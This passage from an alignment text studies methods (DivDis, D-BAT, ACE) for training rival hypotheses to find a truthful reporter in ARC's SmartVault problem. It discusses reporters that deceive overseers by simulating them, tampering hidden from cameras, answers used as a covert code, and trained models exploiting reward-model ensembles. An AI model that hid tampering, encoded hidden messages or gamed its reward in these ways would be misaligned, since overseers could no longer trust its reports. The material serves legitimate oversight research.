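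Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that each method suits a different kind of pool. (OOD, "out of distribution", refers to inputs of a different kind from the training data.) They took the horizontal line as the shortcut that training finds by default and the vertical line as the correct rule, then worked out what each method would learn next. To make the comparison with D-BAT fair, they used a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses in sequence.

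At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the vertical line and DivDis finds the diagonal. At 0.5, DivDis finds the vertical line, while D-BAT finds the exact reverse of the shortcut, which gets every labelled point wrong. The proof assumes fully confident classifiers, for which a single agreement on the pool makes the penalty infinite. Classifiers that Benoit and colleagues trained with a large weight on the penalty behaved similarly.

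The rate of 0.5 is exact for DivDis only when the two answers for each concept are equally common. Daniels and colleagues prove that in general DivDis needs a mix rate of *P*₁(0)*P*₂(1) + *P*₁(1)*P*₂(0), which is how often the two concepts would differ if they were independent. If 90% of the animals were cows and 90% of the backgrounds were grass, the ideal rate would be 0.18.

### ACE: disagreement on selected inputs

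ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in 2025, replaces a fixed assumption about the mix rate with a lower bound that the developers set. Two heads that start from different random values usually differ slightly on some inputs. ACE strengthens the disagreement only on the pool inputs where the heads already differ most.

Let *n* be the number of inputs in the pool and *b* the lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads, ACE selects the *k* inputs with the highest values of *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), where head 1 leans towards "cow" and head 2 towards "camel", and another *k* with the highest values of (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂, where they lean the other way. By default *k* is *nb*/2, rounded down. ACE then treats these leanings as if they were labels. To the usual error on the labelled data it adds

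(1/*k*) Σ [−ln *p*₁ − ln(1 − *p*₂)] + (1/*k*) Σ [−ln(1 − *p*₁) − ln *p*₂],

where the left-hand sum runs over the *k* inputs selected for "cow, camel" and the right-hand sum over those selected for "camel, cow". The developers can give the added terms more or less weight. After every update ACE makes the selection again, and it raises *b* gradually from zero so that early, unreliable leanings count for little.

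The table shows how this might look for the ten photographs partway through training.

| Photograph | How many | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) | (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Camel on sand | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cow on sand | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Camel on grass | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

With *b* = 0.2, *k* is 1. ACE selects the cow on sand for "cow, camel" and the camel on grass for "camel, cow", and each adds −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7, or about 0.87, to the loss. To reduce this loss, head 1 must become more confident about the animal in both photographs and head 2 more confident about the background. The added terms don't include the eight ordinary photographs, and they reach zero when the heads become the right pair. If the developers had set *b* to 0.6, *k* would be 3. Only one photograph fits each description,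 so ACE would push the heads towards wrong answers on the other two it selected for each.

The next table compares the penalties that the three methods assign to the right pair when both classifiers are fully confident. A method can reliably favour the right pair only if this penalty is zero, the lowest possible value.

| Pool of ten | Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
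| 4 cows on grass, 4 camels on sand, 1 cow on sand, 1 camel on grass | 0.2 | 0.19 | Infinite | 0 |
| 2 cows on grass, 3 camels on sand, 3 cows on sand, 2 camels on grass | 0.5 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| 5 cows on sand, 5 camels on grass | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Daniels and colleagues prove the general result for two hypotheses. The right pair minimises the D-BAT loss only at a mix rate of 1, the DivDis loss only at the rate for independent concepts, and the ACE loss whenever the bound for each direction of disagreement is no higher than the true rate. They point out that minimising the loss is a weak requirement. The right pair also minimises the ordinary training loss, which has no disagreement term, because it fits the labels perfectly, but so do countless other pairs. The proof shows that ACE doesn't penalise the right pair, but not that training will find it.

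ACE can also train all its heads together without the instability that led Pagliardini and colleagues to train their models in sequence. Developers can tune it without labels from the pool by computing the same loss on inputs held out from training. Across the datasets that Daniels and colleagues tested, lower held-out loss correlated almost perfectly with higher test accuracy for ACE, while for DivDis and D-BAT the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate.

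### Early results

The 2022 experiments showed that these methods could break a complete correlation, where a shortcut predicts every training label. The standard test uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water and land. In the original training set, the bird matches its background in all but 240 of 4,795 pictures. Lee and colleagues removed those 240 to make Waterbirds-CC, so the background predicts every training label. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst.

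Ordinary training on Waterbirds-CC scored 7.0% by this measure, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because a background classifier gets nearly every mismatched picture wrong. Group DRO, an established method that gives extra weight to the groups a model handles badly, reached 47.1%, as the training set contained no mismatched pictures for it to weight. DivDis reached 82.4%. Lee and colleagues also trained two ordinary models separately and used labels to choose the better one. This gave only 36.0%, so the labels were of little use without a method that produced a good classifier to choose.

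They also measured how many labels DivDis needed. On Waterbirds-CC and on CelebA-CC, a similar set of celebrity photographs, they gave DivDis and two alternatives between 4 and 128 labelled pictures each from the test population. One alternative added mismatched pictures to ordinary training, and the other trained a network on the original data and then retrained its last layer on a balanced set of new pictures. DivDis with 4 labels had better worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128. Part of this advantage comes from the pool, which only DivDis used.

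The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays, where the shortcut, a chest drain, occurred naturally in the data. Lee and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with a collapsed lung higher than a random patient without one. For patients with no drain, AUROC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it barely changed. The researchers had also balanced the pool to include equal numbers of images with and without a drain.

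Pagliardini and colleagues reported equally large gains on artificial problems. In one, each handwritten digit had its own colour during training and a random colour in the test. Accuracy rose from 12.3%, close to chance for ten digits, to 90.2%. On images that joined a digit to a car or truck, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. When the pool for that problem contained other objects, such as frogs and cats, but no cars or trucks, D-BAT reached only 58.0%. The researchers chose between their two models using labelled validation images in which the shortcut no longer worked, so the results depended on somebody knowing the right answers in cases that separate the rival hypotheses.

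In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) criticised DivDis and D-BAT for learning only two models. Their own method trains many models to respond to different small changes in the input. They expected both earlier methods to do badly on collages of four images, any one of which predicts the label. When Lee and colleagues tried DivDis with four heads on such collages, it found more than two rules but largely missed the hardest, which was vehicles. The best head for each feature scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on vehicles, where guessing would give 50%.

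### ACE across different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested whether the mix rate matters as much as the proofs suggest. They used six datasets with complete correlations: a grid of points, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" revealed which pairs were contradictory. For each dataset they made pools with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran every method three times on each pool. They scored the methods on both concepts together and used the test labels to match each head to a concept. The scores therefore measure how well a method finds both hypotheses, but not the difficulty of choosing between them.

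The results mostly followed the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat every other method at mix rates of 0.5 and above, including DivDis and D-BAT at their own best rates, but did poorly below 0.5. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose, even though its assumption still held. A very cautious bound leaves ACE with few inputs to learn from, so developers need a bound that is correct and fairly close to the true rate.

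It may be possible to estimate the true mix rate from ACE's held-out loss, which should stay about the same as the bound rises and then increase once the bound passes the true rate. Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with many bounds and found that the loss gave a very strong signal on the artificial image datasets and a moderately strong one on the realistic ones. But they used the true mix rates and test results to help choose their cut-off for a "substantial" increase, so nobody yet knows how well the same cut-off would work on a new problem.

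They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures break the pattern. The figures are percentages, with the spread between runs after the ± signs.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
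| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in the worst group is well within the spread. Its advantage on backgrounds is much clearer, at 90.7% against 72.9%. This matters for oversight because developers don't know in advance which hypothesis they will want. If the labels had been about backgrounds, DivDis would have offered a much less accurate classifier than ACE.

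The low scores of the older methods are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy of at least 81.0% for DivDis on this benchmark, against 67.7% here, but they used labelled test-like pictures for tuning. For D-BAT, Daniels and colleagues gave the disagreement penalty a weight of 0.15, chosen without such labels. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation pictures to choose a weight of 0.0001 and reported an average accuracy of 88.7%. ACE probably does better when developers have no labels for tuning, but the table doesn't show that it would beat a well-tuned version of DivDis or D-BAT.

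### Sensitivity to the pool, the architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues found that the success of DivDis and D-BAT depends heavily on choices that have little to do with disagreement. The researchers assumed that someone would always pick the best available hypothesis, so their results show only whether the methods find a good hypothesis.

On the digits joined to vehicles, moving the mix rate away from the best value for a method lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and adjusting the weight on disagreement didn't make up for it. The effect was much weaker on CelebA-CC. D-BAT scored 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, and the sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1% at those rates. Both fell to about 74% at a mix rate of 0, where the pool contains nothing to separate the concepts. For realistic photographs, having some separating cases in the pool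 may matter more than having the ideal number.

The choice of network made a larger difference. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, the earlier training that gives a network general visual features. On Waterbirds-CC, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave DivDis a worst-group accuracy of 70.5% and D-BAT 67.7%. The same architecture without pretraining gave 25.0% and 15.0%. The second-best combination was about 21 points behind the best for DivDis and 10 for D-BAT. The best network also varied by problem. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet gave both methods their best results on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of household and office items, but gave DivDis only 22.7% on Waterbirds-CC.

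Extra hypotheses didn't compensate for a poor choice of network. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, going from two hypotheses to five left D-BAT's best result at 57.1% and changed DivDis's by no more than about two points. Increasing the number of heads to 64 made DivDis worse, perhaps because its loss averages over so many pairs of heads.

A proof in the same paper helps explain why diversity isn't enough. For a pool of *N* inputs with two possible answers, there can be 2*N* − 1 hypotheses that all fit the labelled data, agree with one another on at most half of the pool, and do no better than guessing. With eight inputs, a developer could collect 15 diverse hypotheses, none of them useful. The proof shows only that this can happen. Networks do much better in practice, but only because their architecture and pretraining already favour features that people find meaningful.

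The best architecture can depend on the pool. Benoit and colleagues built a training set from small photographs in which the correct rule coincided with two shortcuts, one that a multilayer perceptron (a simple, fully connected network) learns readily and one that a ResNet-18 learns readily. They ran D-BAT with two pools. When the perceptron's shortcut was always wrong on the pool and the ResNet's was right half the time, the perceptron reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet 56.7%. When they swapped the roles of the two shortcuts, the perceptron fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%. To predict which network would succeed, a developer would need to know how often each network's shortcut was wrong on the pool, and measuring that directly requires labels.

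### What the benchmarks have in common

In nearly all of these experiments, people can easily name both concepts. The researchers had to know both in advance, because they made Waterbirds-CC by removing every picture in which the bird and the background did not match, and worst-group accuracy requires a record of both for each test picture. The main exceptions are problems such as Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. DivDis improved accuracy there to 90.4% and D-BAT to 93.1%, although nobody had specified the shortcut.

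The pools also contain cases that separate the concepts, usually many. Even at the lowest mix rate Daniels and colleagues tested, 0.1, one picture in ten separates the concepts. For a truthful reporter and a human simulator, the mix rate is the share of the pool on which the overseer would be wrong, assuming the predictor is right. ACE would need a lower bound on that share. In the SmartVault, the developers would have to estimate how often the plans in the pool deceive them without being able to recognise which ones do.

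As with the cow in the desert, someone can label a separating case once a method has found it. Identifying a tumour or a collapsed lung takes a specialist, but the researchers already had specialists' answers. This is why 4 labels could help more than 128, because DivDis had reduced the problem to a choice between two classifiers, and a person could label the pictures that separated them.

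## Whether the truthful hypothesis will be among the rivals found

A few labels are enough to choose the best hypothesis a method has found, but not to find one it missed, which is why Benoit and colleagues call the search for hypotheses the most critical stage. For the SmartVault, at least one head has to be a truthful reporter, or close enough to one to report the thefts that matter.

The Alignment Research Center saw reasons to doubt that the truthful hypothesis would be among those found. Its 2022 review of contest entries described several ways to train varied reporters and how each could fail. The failures mostly depend on the pessimistic assumption that simulating the overseer is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state truthfully. If so, training that rewards only variety can more easily produce a variety of human simulators than a set that includes a truthful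 reporter.

### Varied reporters without a truthful one

Some entrants proposed training many reporters on different data or from different random seeds, and keeping those that agree with the rest. This could remove an occasional bad reporter from a mostly truthful ensemble, but it can't produce a truthful reporter if the ensemble has none. If training favours human simulators, most of the reporters will be simulators. In an ensemble of nine similar simulators and one truthful reporter, the rule would discard the truthful one.

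Another proposal was to give each reporter only a random subset of the predictor's activations, the numbers that its units produce for a scene. Some subsets might contain enough information to tell what happened but too little to work out what the overseer would believe. A reporter trained on such a subset could fit the labels only by being truthful.

This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose each reporter receives a random half of the activations, translation needs ten particular ones, and any of 40 separate groups of three is enough to simulate the overseer. About one subset in 1,000 contains all ten, and 99.5% of subsets contain at least one complete group of three, so only about one reporter in 200,000 could translate but not simulate.

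Other entrants wanted to reward varied answers directly. A human simulator's answers depend only on the observations, so a developer might reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's state.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Where the overseer would be unsure, this reporter picks an answer at random, giving each answer the probability the overseer would give it. Let *p* be the overseer's probability for "Yes" after seeing the footage. The reporter scrambles some irrelevant part of the predictor's state *z* to get a number *u*(*z*) between 0 and 1, and answers "Yes" when *u*(*z*) is below *p*. On checkable cases *p* is close to 0 or 1, so the reporter fits the labels. On scenes where *p* is 0.7, two such reporters with unrelated scramblings disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3,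 or 42%, of the time, and neither uses the predictor's information about the diamond.

The same problem affects DivDis, D-BAT, ACE and any other method whose loss depends only on the heads' answers. Suppose a pool of 100 scenes contains 40 obvious thefts, 40 scenes where the diamond is safe, and 20 thefts that leave no trace in the footage. Head 1 is a human simulator that answers "No" for the obvious thefts and "Yes" for the other 60 scenes. If head 2 is truthful, it also answers "No" for the 20 hidden thefts. If head 2 instead answers "No" for the obvious thefts and a different 20 of the 60 normal-looking scenes, the two heads give each combination of answers just as often, so the mutual information is still about 0.29. The D-BAT and ACE penalties are also unchanged if the heads' confidence levels stay the same.

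There are about 4 quadrillion ways to choose 20 scenes out of 60, and only one of them is right. A network couldn't easily learn most of the others, since they follow no simple rule. The disagreement term scores all these choices equally, so in practice the network's inductive biases have to steer head 2 towards the truth.

Several entrants tried to repair the idea by rewarding answers that are useful to a second AI, such as for guessing the predictor's activations. Scrambled answers might be of little use to the second AI because they are hard to unscramble. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could instead use its answers as a code. When the footage doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the camera, the reporter could choose "Yes" or "No" to encode the information it needed to pass on. The organisation considered this a substantial extra assumption once the developers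 also required the answers to be consistent, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this harder counterexample could defeat. Proposals that simply rewarded variety received only honourable mentions.

### Disagreement about something irrelevant

A head could also disagree for the wrong reason without a scrambling function, by relying on a real but unrelated feature. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For example, if all the labelled scenes took place in daylight, a head that reports a theft whenever it is dark would fit every label and disagree with the human simulator about most night scenes.

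Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen pool can introduce a new shortcut. D-BAT fails to produce useful diversity when distinguishing the pool from the training data is easier than learning another feature of the task. The SmartVault seems vulnerable to this, because the labelled scenes come from a weak AI and the pool may come from a strong one. If the strong AI's plans are always longer, a second model could answer as the overseer would when the plan is short and give the opposite answer when it is long. It would make no mistakes on the labelled scenes and would disagree with the human simulator on the entire pool, which is the best possible score under D-BAT. A truthful reporter would score worse, because it agrees with the human simulator whenever a plan is what it seems.

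The proof that D-BAT learns shape after colour doesn't cover this case, because the objects in the proof have only those two features. Pagliardini and colleagues expect the result to carry over when the pool contains features in many combinations. For the vault, the pool would have to include short and long plans, by day and by night, with and without hidden tampering. Developers can vary the length and the lighting, but they can vary the hidden tampering only if they know how to produce it.

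Daniels and colleagues see a similar danger when every input in the pool is harder than the labelled ones, because the heads may then disagree about cases where the two concepts agree. They suggest penalising differences between the network's internal representations of the labelled data and of the pool. This could stop a head from using plan length, but it might also erase the signs of hidden tampering if tampering, too, occurs only in the pool.

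### A simulator for every level of skill

Christiano and colleagues described human simulators that imitate overseers at several levels of skill, and a disagreement method could find any of them. The Alignment Research Center writes *H*(*n*) for the *n*th in a sequence of increasingly careful or well-informed overseers whose judgements eventually become correct. The table shows how reporters that simulate three of these overseers might answer "Is the diamond still there?"

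| What happens | Truthful reporter | Simulates a casual viewer | Simulates a careful viewer | Simulates a viewer with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A theft behind a screen that shows in one frame | No | Yes | No | No |
| A theft hidden by an obscure flaw in the camera's software | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A theft hidden by the transistor attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

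Suppose a disagreement method finds the last two simulators. They disagree about the software flaw, a security expert examines the camera, and the developers keep the reporter that was right. The method has worked as intended, but the chosen reporter still misses the transistor attack. When two heads disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right about that case, but both can be wrong about others, including all the cases that no overseer can check.

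Some contest entrants hoped that a reporter trained on labels from *H*(1) up to some *H*(*N*) would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that training might produce a simulator of some *H*(*M*) slightly beyond *H*(*N*), which would still miss some tampering. Developers could label each example with its value of *n* and then ask the reporter for answers at a very high *n*. But the reporter might have learned to model the process that produced the data, and its answers could be poor for a value of *n* that the process would never produce.

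More heads would allow more hypotheses, but the number of ways to disagree grows much faster than the number of heads. *F* heads that each answer "Yes" or "No" can produce 2^*F* patterns of answers. Two of these are unanimous, so 2^*F* − 2 are disagreements. By default, ACE divides its lower bound on the mix rate equally among these patterns of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 pool inputs in their image and text experiments. The following numbers assume that batch size and a bound of 0.5.

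| Heads | Patterns of disagreement | Inputs that ACE would select per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 |
| 6 | 62 | 0 |

Many of the patterns may also never occur. The four reporters in the vault example produce only three patterns of disagreement, so with equal shares ACE would push four heads towards eleven others that match nothing in the pool. The developers could set a separate bound for each pattern if they knew which ones to expect. A variant of ACE instead drops the equal shares and selects the most probable combinations of input and pattern from the whole batch. Daniels and colleagues trained two heads in all their experiments, so we don't yet know how well either option works with more.

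The order in which a method finds hypotheses matters too. Pagliardini and colleagues say that D-BAT looks for a good hypothesis among the few simplest ones, and Benoit and colleagues found that the second hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis were still easy for the network to learn. This preference for simple hypotheses usually helps, because it keeps the heads from learning arbitrary rules. But if dozens of simulators are simpler than the truthful reporter, a method that finds the simplest hypotheses first would need dozens of heads to reach it. With four heads, DivDis largely missed the hardest of the four features in the image collages.

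### Errors that separately trained models share

Developers might hope to get variety without a disagreement loss by training several models separately or using models from different companies. An early test used reward models, which score an AI's answers by how much people would probably like them. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

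The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but they often disagreed on other data. On two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Averaging five models therefore worked better than using one. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the ensemble's chosen summaries above unselected ones 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single model's choices.

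However, when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score well with the ensemble, it learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. In one task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were in list format, but after training roughly 50% of the model's answers were. In another task, the summaries doubled in length. None of the members' scores indicated these changes. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles express uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

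This was a shortcut ambiguity, because a person could easily have seen that there were too many lists, but the ensemble still failed to reveal it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with an ensemble of language models that judged solutions to school maths problems. The trained model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward it received from the ensemble kept rising.

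Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

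Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy directly. Their measure is

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is how often two models agree and *c*ₑ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The average κ rose with accuracy, so the models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

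More recent models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation (ρ) between their errors was 0.56. The paper estimates that *n* correlated judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which makes these three equivalent to about 1.4. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of smaller open-weight models was only 0.07, so mixing the two may add more variety than adding another frontier model.

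These correlations are hard to interpret because some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish, depending on which models and questions the analyst includes and on what counts as independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but even ideal forecasters would show some correlation, since an unlikely outcome counts as an error for all of them. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the smaller models' errors to measure it. After the adjustment, the correlation between frontier models hardly changed on one of their two datasets and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Some of the shared errors may also come from the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which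 found correlated errors across two kinds of AI judge, lists unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes.

These studies show that models trained separately, even by different companies, can have the same blind spots. None of the studies trained models to disagree, so they don't show that DivDis or ACE would fail. But several heads on one predictor start with more in common than separately trained models do, and a disagreement loss can separate them only where the pool contains suitable cases.

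### Reasons to expect a truthful reporter

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both mention evidence that large networks develop similar internal representations, which might help explain the shared mistakes. This evidence also gives some support to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same concepts, including many that people use. If "the diamond is in the room" is such a concept, a capable predictor probably represents it fairly directly, so a truthful reporter may be simple after all.

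Daniels and colleagues use this idea to explain why ACE finds meaningful concepts. A network places similar inputs close together in its internal space, where they may form dense clusters with gaps between them. ACE trains its heads to give confident answers on the selected inputs, which pushes the boundary between "Yes" and "No" away from those inputs and into the gaps. If human concepts also divide the space along gaps, the heads should tend to learn those concepts rather than mixtures of them.

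This is a reasonable answer to the random-seed counterexample. A scrambled reporter gives opposite answers to nearly identical scenes, so its boundary would have to cut through the clusters. It is a weaker answer to the other objections. Day and night scenes probably form separate clusters, and so might scenes that a person would and wouldn't find convincing. The predictor's knowledge also may not form suitable clusters. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting "not" changes the internal state only slightly but reverses the meaning.

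There is also some direct evidence that models can learn to answer correctly rather than imitate a flawed supervisor. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues on 15 language tasks, training larger models on the labels of smaller ones. On test questions that the small supervisor got wrong but the large model could answer after training on correct labels, the large models trained on the supervisor's labels were right 71.9% of the time. They had evidently learned something closer to the task than to a simulation of the supervisor. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, provide further evidence that language models represent whether statements are true.

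This result is encouraging for disagreement methods because it suggests that a roughly truthful hypothesis can be easy to learn. But a small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger model to predict, whereas the SmartVault's predictor may already model human thinking well. The experiment also used only questions that the large model could answer, so it provides little evidence about knowledge that is harder to extract.

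The Alignment Research Center says that including even one truthful reporter in the ensemble would capture most of the value. One would be enough if any single alarm made a plan suspect, but irrelevant disagreements would also raise alarms. If ten reporters each independently gave false alarms on 10% of safe plans, about 65% of safe plans would set off at least one alarm.

One proposal is to train a truthful reporter early, while translation is still easy. The developers would train a series of gradually more powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and favour small changes from one reporter to the next. For a very simple predictor, truthful translation may be the simplest way to fit the labels. After that, updating the translation might always be easier than switching to a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers hope, more generally,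 that a model which becomes honest early in training will need only small updates to stay honest.

This could fail if a predictor acquires a fundamentally new way of forecasting, even one it uses very little at first. The reporter would then need an entirely new translation for that part of the predictor's knowledge, and adding a human simulator could be easier. The reporter might then answer truthfully about some scenes and simulate the overseer for others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

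## Finding a case where the rivals differ and deciding who is right

Even if an ensemble contains both a truthful reporter and a human simulator, developers still have to find a scene on which the two give different answers and then work out which answer is right. A method can find such a scene but have no way to tell which answer is right.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 SmartVault scenes, the overseer can reliably tell whether the diamond is still there in 900. In the other 100, a strong AI operated the actuators in ways that nobody can follow, and the footage shows an undisturbed diamond. The diamond is still there in 90 of these, but in the remaining ten a thief has taken it, and the tampering left no trace in the footage. The predictor represents all of this correctly, so the reporters answer "Is the diamond still there?" as follows.

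| Scenes | Number | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 900 | Right every time | Right every time |
| Uncheckable, diamond in place | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Uncheckable, diamond stolen | 10 | No | Yes |

### When a disagreement is visible

Lee and colleagues put rules in the same class if they fit the labels and give the same answers on the whole pool. DivDis searches among these classes, so it treats rules in the same class as a single hypothesis.

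If a network could learn any rule, the 900 checkable labels would leave 2^100 classes, or about 10^30, because each of the 100 uncheckable scenes could have either label. If we assume that the ensemble holds only the two reporters, two classes remain, and they differ on ten scenes.

If those ten scenes are removed from the pool, the reporters give the same answer on all 990 remaining scenes, so they fall into a single class. Anything a method calculates from their answers, such as the number of correct labels or the rate of disagreement, is the same whichever reporter it uses. The overseer could label all 990 scenes without detecting the ambiguity. DivDis would even treat the pair as a failure, because two heads that always agree have the highest mutual information possible for their proportions of "Yes" and "No". Further training would push their answers apart, probably by making one of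 them worse.

The definition covers only answers, but real heads also produce probabilities. Two heads might both answer "Yes" to a scene, one with 99% confidence and the other with 70%, which could be weak evidence that they follow different rules. But a head that simulates an overseer who is sure of the footage wouldn't show this difference in confidence.

With the ten thefts back in the pool, the difference is easy to find. A computer can compare two heads' answers without knowing which is right, and the disagreement terms in DivDis, D-BAT and ACE don't use labels from the pool. The difference can therefore be detected even though the overseer can't judge the ten scenes. An uncheckable ambiguity is detectable as long as the pool contains some of the uncheckable scenes on which the rivals differ.

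### Getting the right scenes into the pool

Lee and colleagues remark that, by choosing the pool, the developers in effect specify which differences between rules matter most to them. For the SmartVault, the obvious source of examples for the pool is the strong AI. The predictor can forecast the outcome of a plan that nobody has carried out, so the developers could fill the pool with proposed plans they would never dare to run.

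Tampering that a trusted person stages is less useful here, because that person's knowledge makes the scene checkable.

Developers could also construct scenes instead of collecting them, by searching for plans on which two heads disagree. In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs to have labelled, a request about an arbitrary input is called a membership query. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a strictly stronger demand on the labeller than answering questions about a pool. The extra demand doesn't matter for detection, because nobody has to supply a label. However, the search may find strange plans that the predictor forecasts badly, and the heads may then disagree about events that the predictor has got wrong.

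None of these sources is guaranteed to reveal an ambiguity. If the heads never disagree, either there is no ambiguity or the pool lacks the scenes that would reveal it. The developers can't inspect the pool for undetectable tampering, but they can at least work out how large a pool they would need. If a share *s* of all scenes separates the reporters, a pool of *n* scenes drawn independently contains none of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*.

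| Share of scenes that separate the reporters | Chance that a pool of 1,000 contains none | Pool needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| None yet | 100% | No pool is large enough |

Unlabelled scenes may be easy enough to obtain that using 30,000 is practical. But one separating scene in a large pool has little effect on training, so rarity also makes it harder to get both reporters into the ensemble, which this example assumes has been done. At the example's rate of 1 in 100, a batch of 64 scenes, the size Daniels and colleagues used, contains 0.64 separating scenes on average. With a lower bound of 0.01, the default version of ACE would round its selection down to zero and apply no disagreement term. The variant that selects across the whole batch would round up and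 pick one scene. But about 53% of batches would contain no separating scene, and in those the variant would train the heads to disagree on a scene where the two concepts agree. Much larger batches would reduce the problem.

The last row of the table covers attacks that appear in no plan until a strong AI devises them during deployment, like the one on the vault's transistors. Developers could keep adding new plans to the pool and compare the heads on each one before carrying it out. If both reporters were still in the ensemble, they would disagree on the first plan that used such an attack. But if the method counted the two as one hypothesis throughout training, nothing would have made it keep both. The developers would probably have to retrain on the enlarged pool, where the new attack would be only one scene among thousands.

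### Why the checkable scenes can't decide

Suppose detection has worked. The developers have two heads, A and B, and a list of ten scenes where A answers "No" and B answers "Yes". A is the truthful reporter, but the developers don't know that.

Each head has a perfect score of 900 out of 900 on the checkable scenes. Bayes' rule shows how much this should affect the developers' opinion:

odds after the labels = odds before × *P*(labels | A is right) / *P*(labels | B is right).

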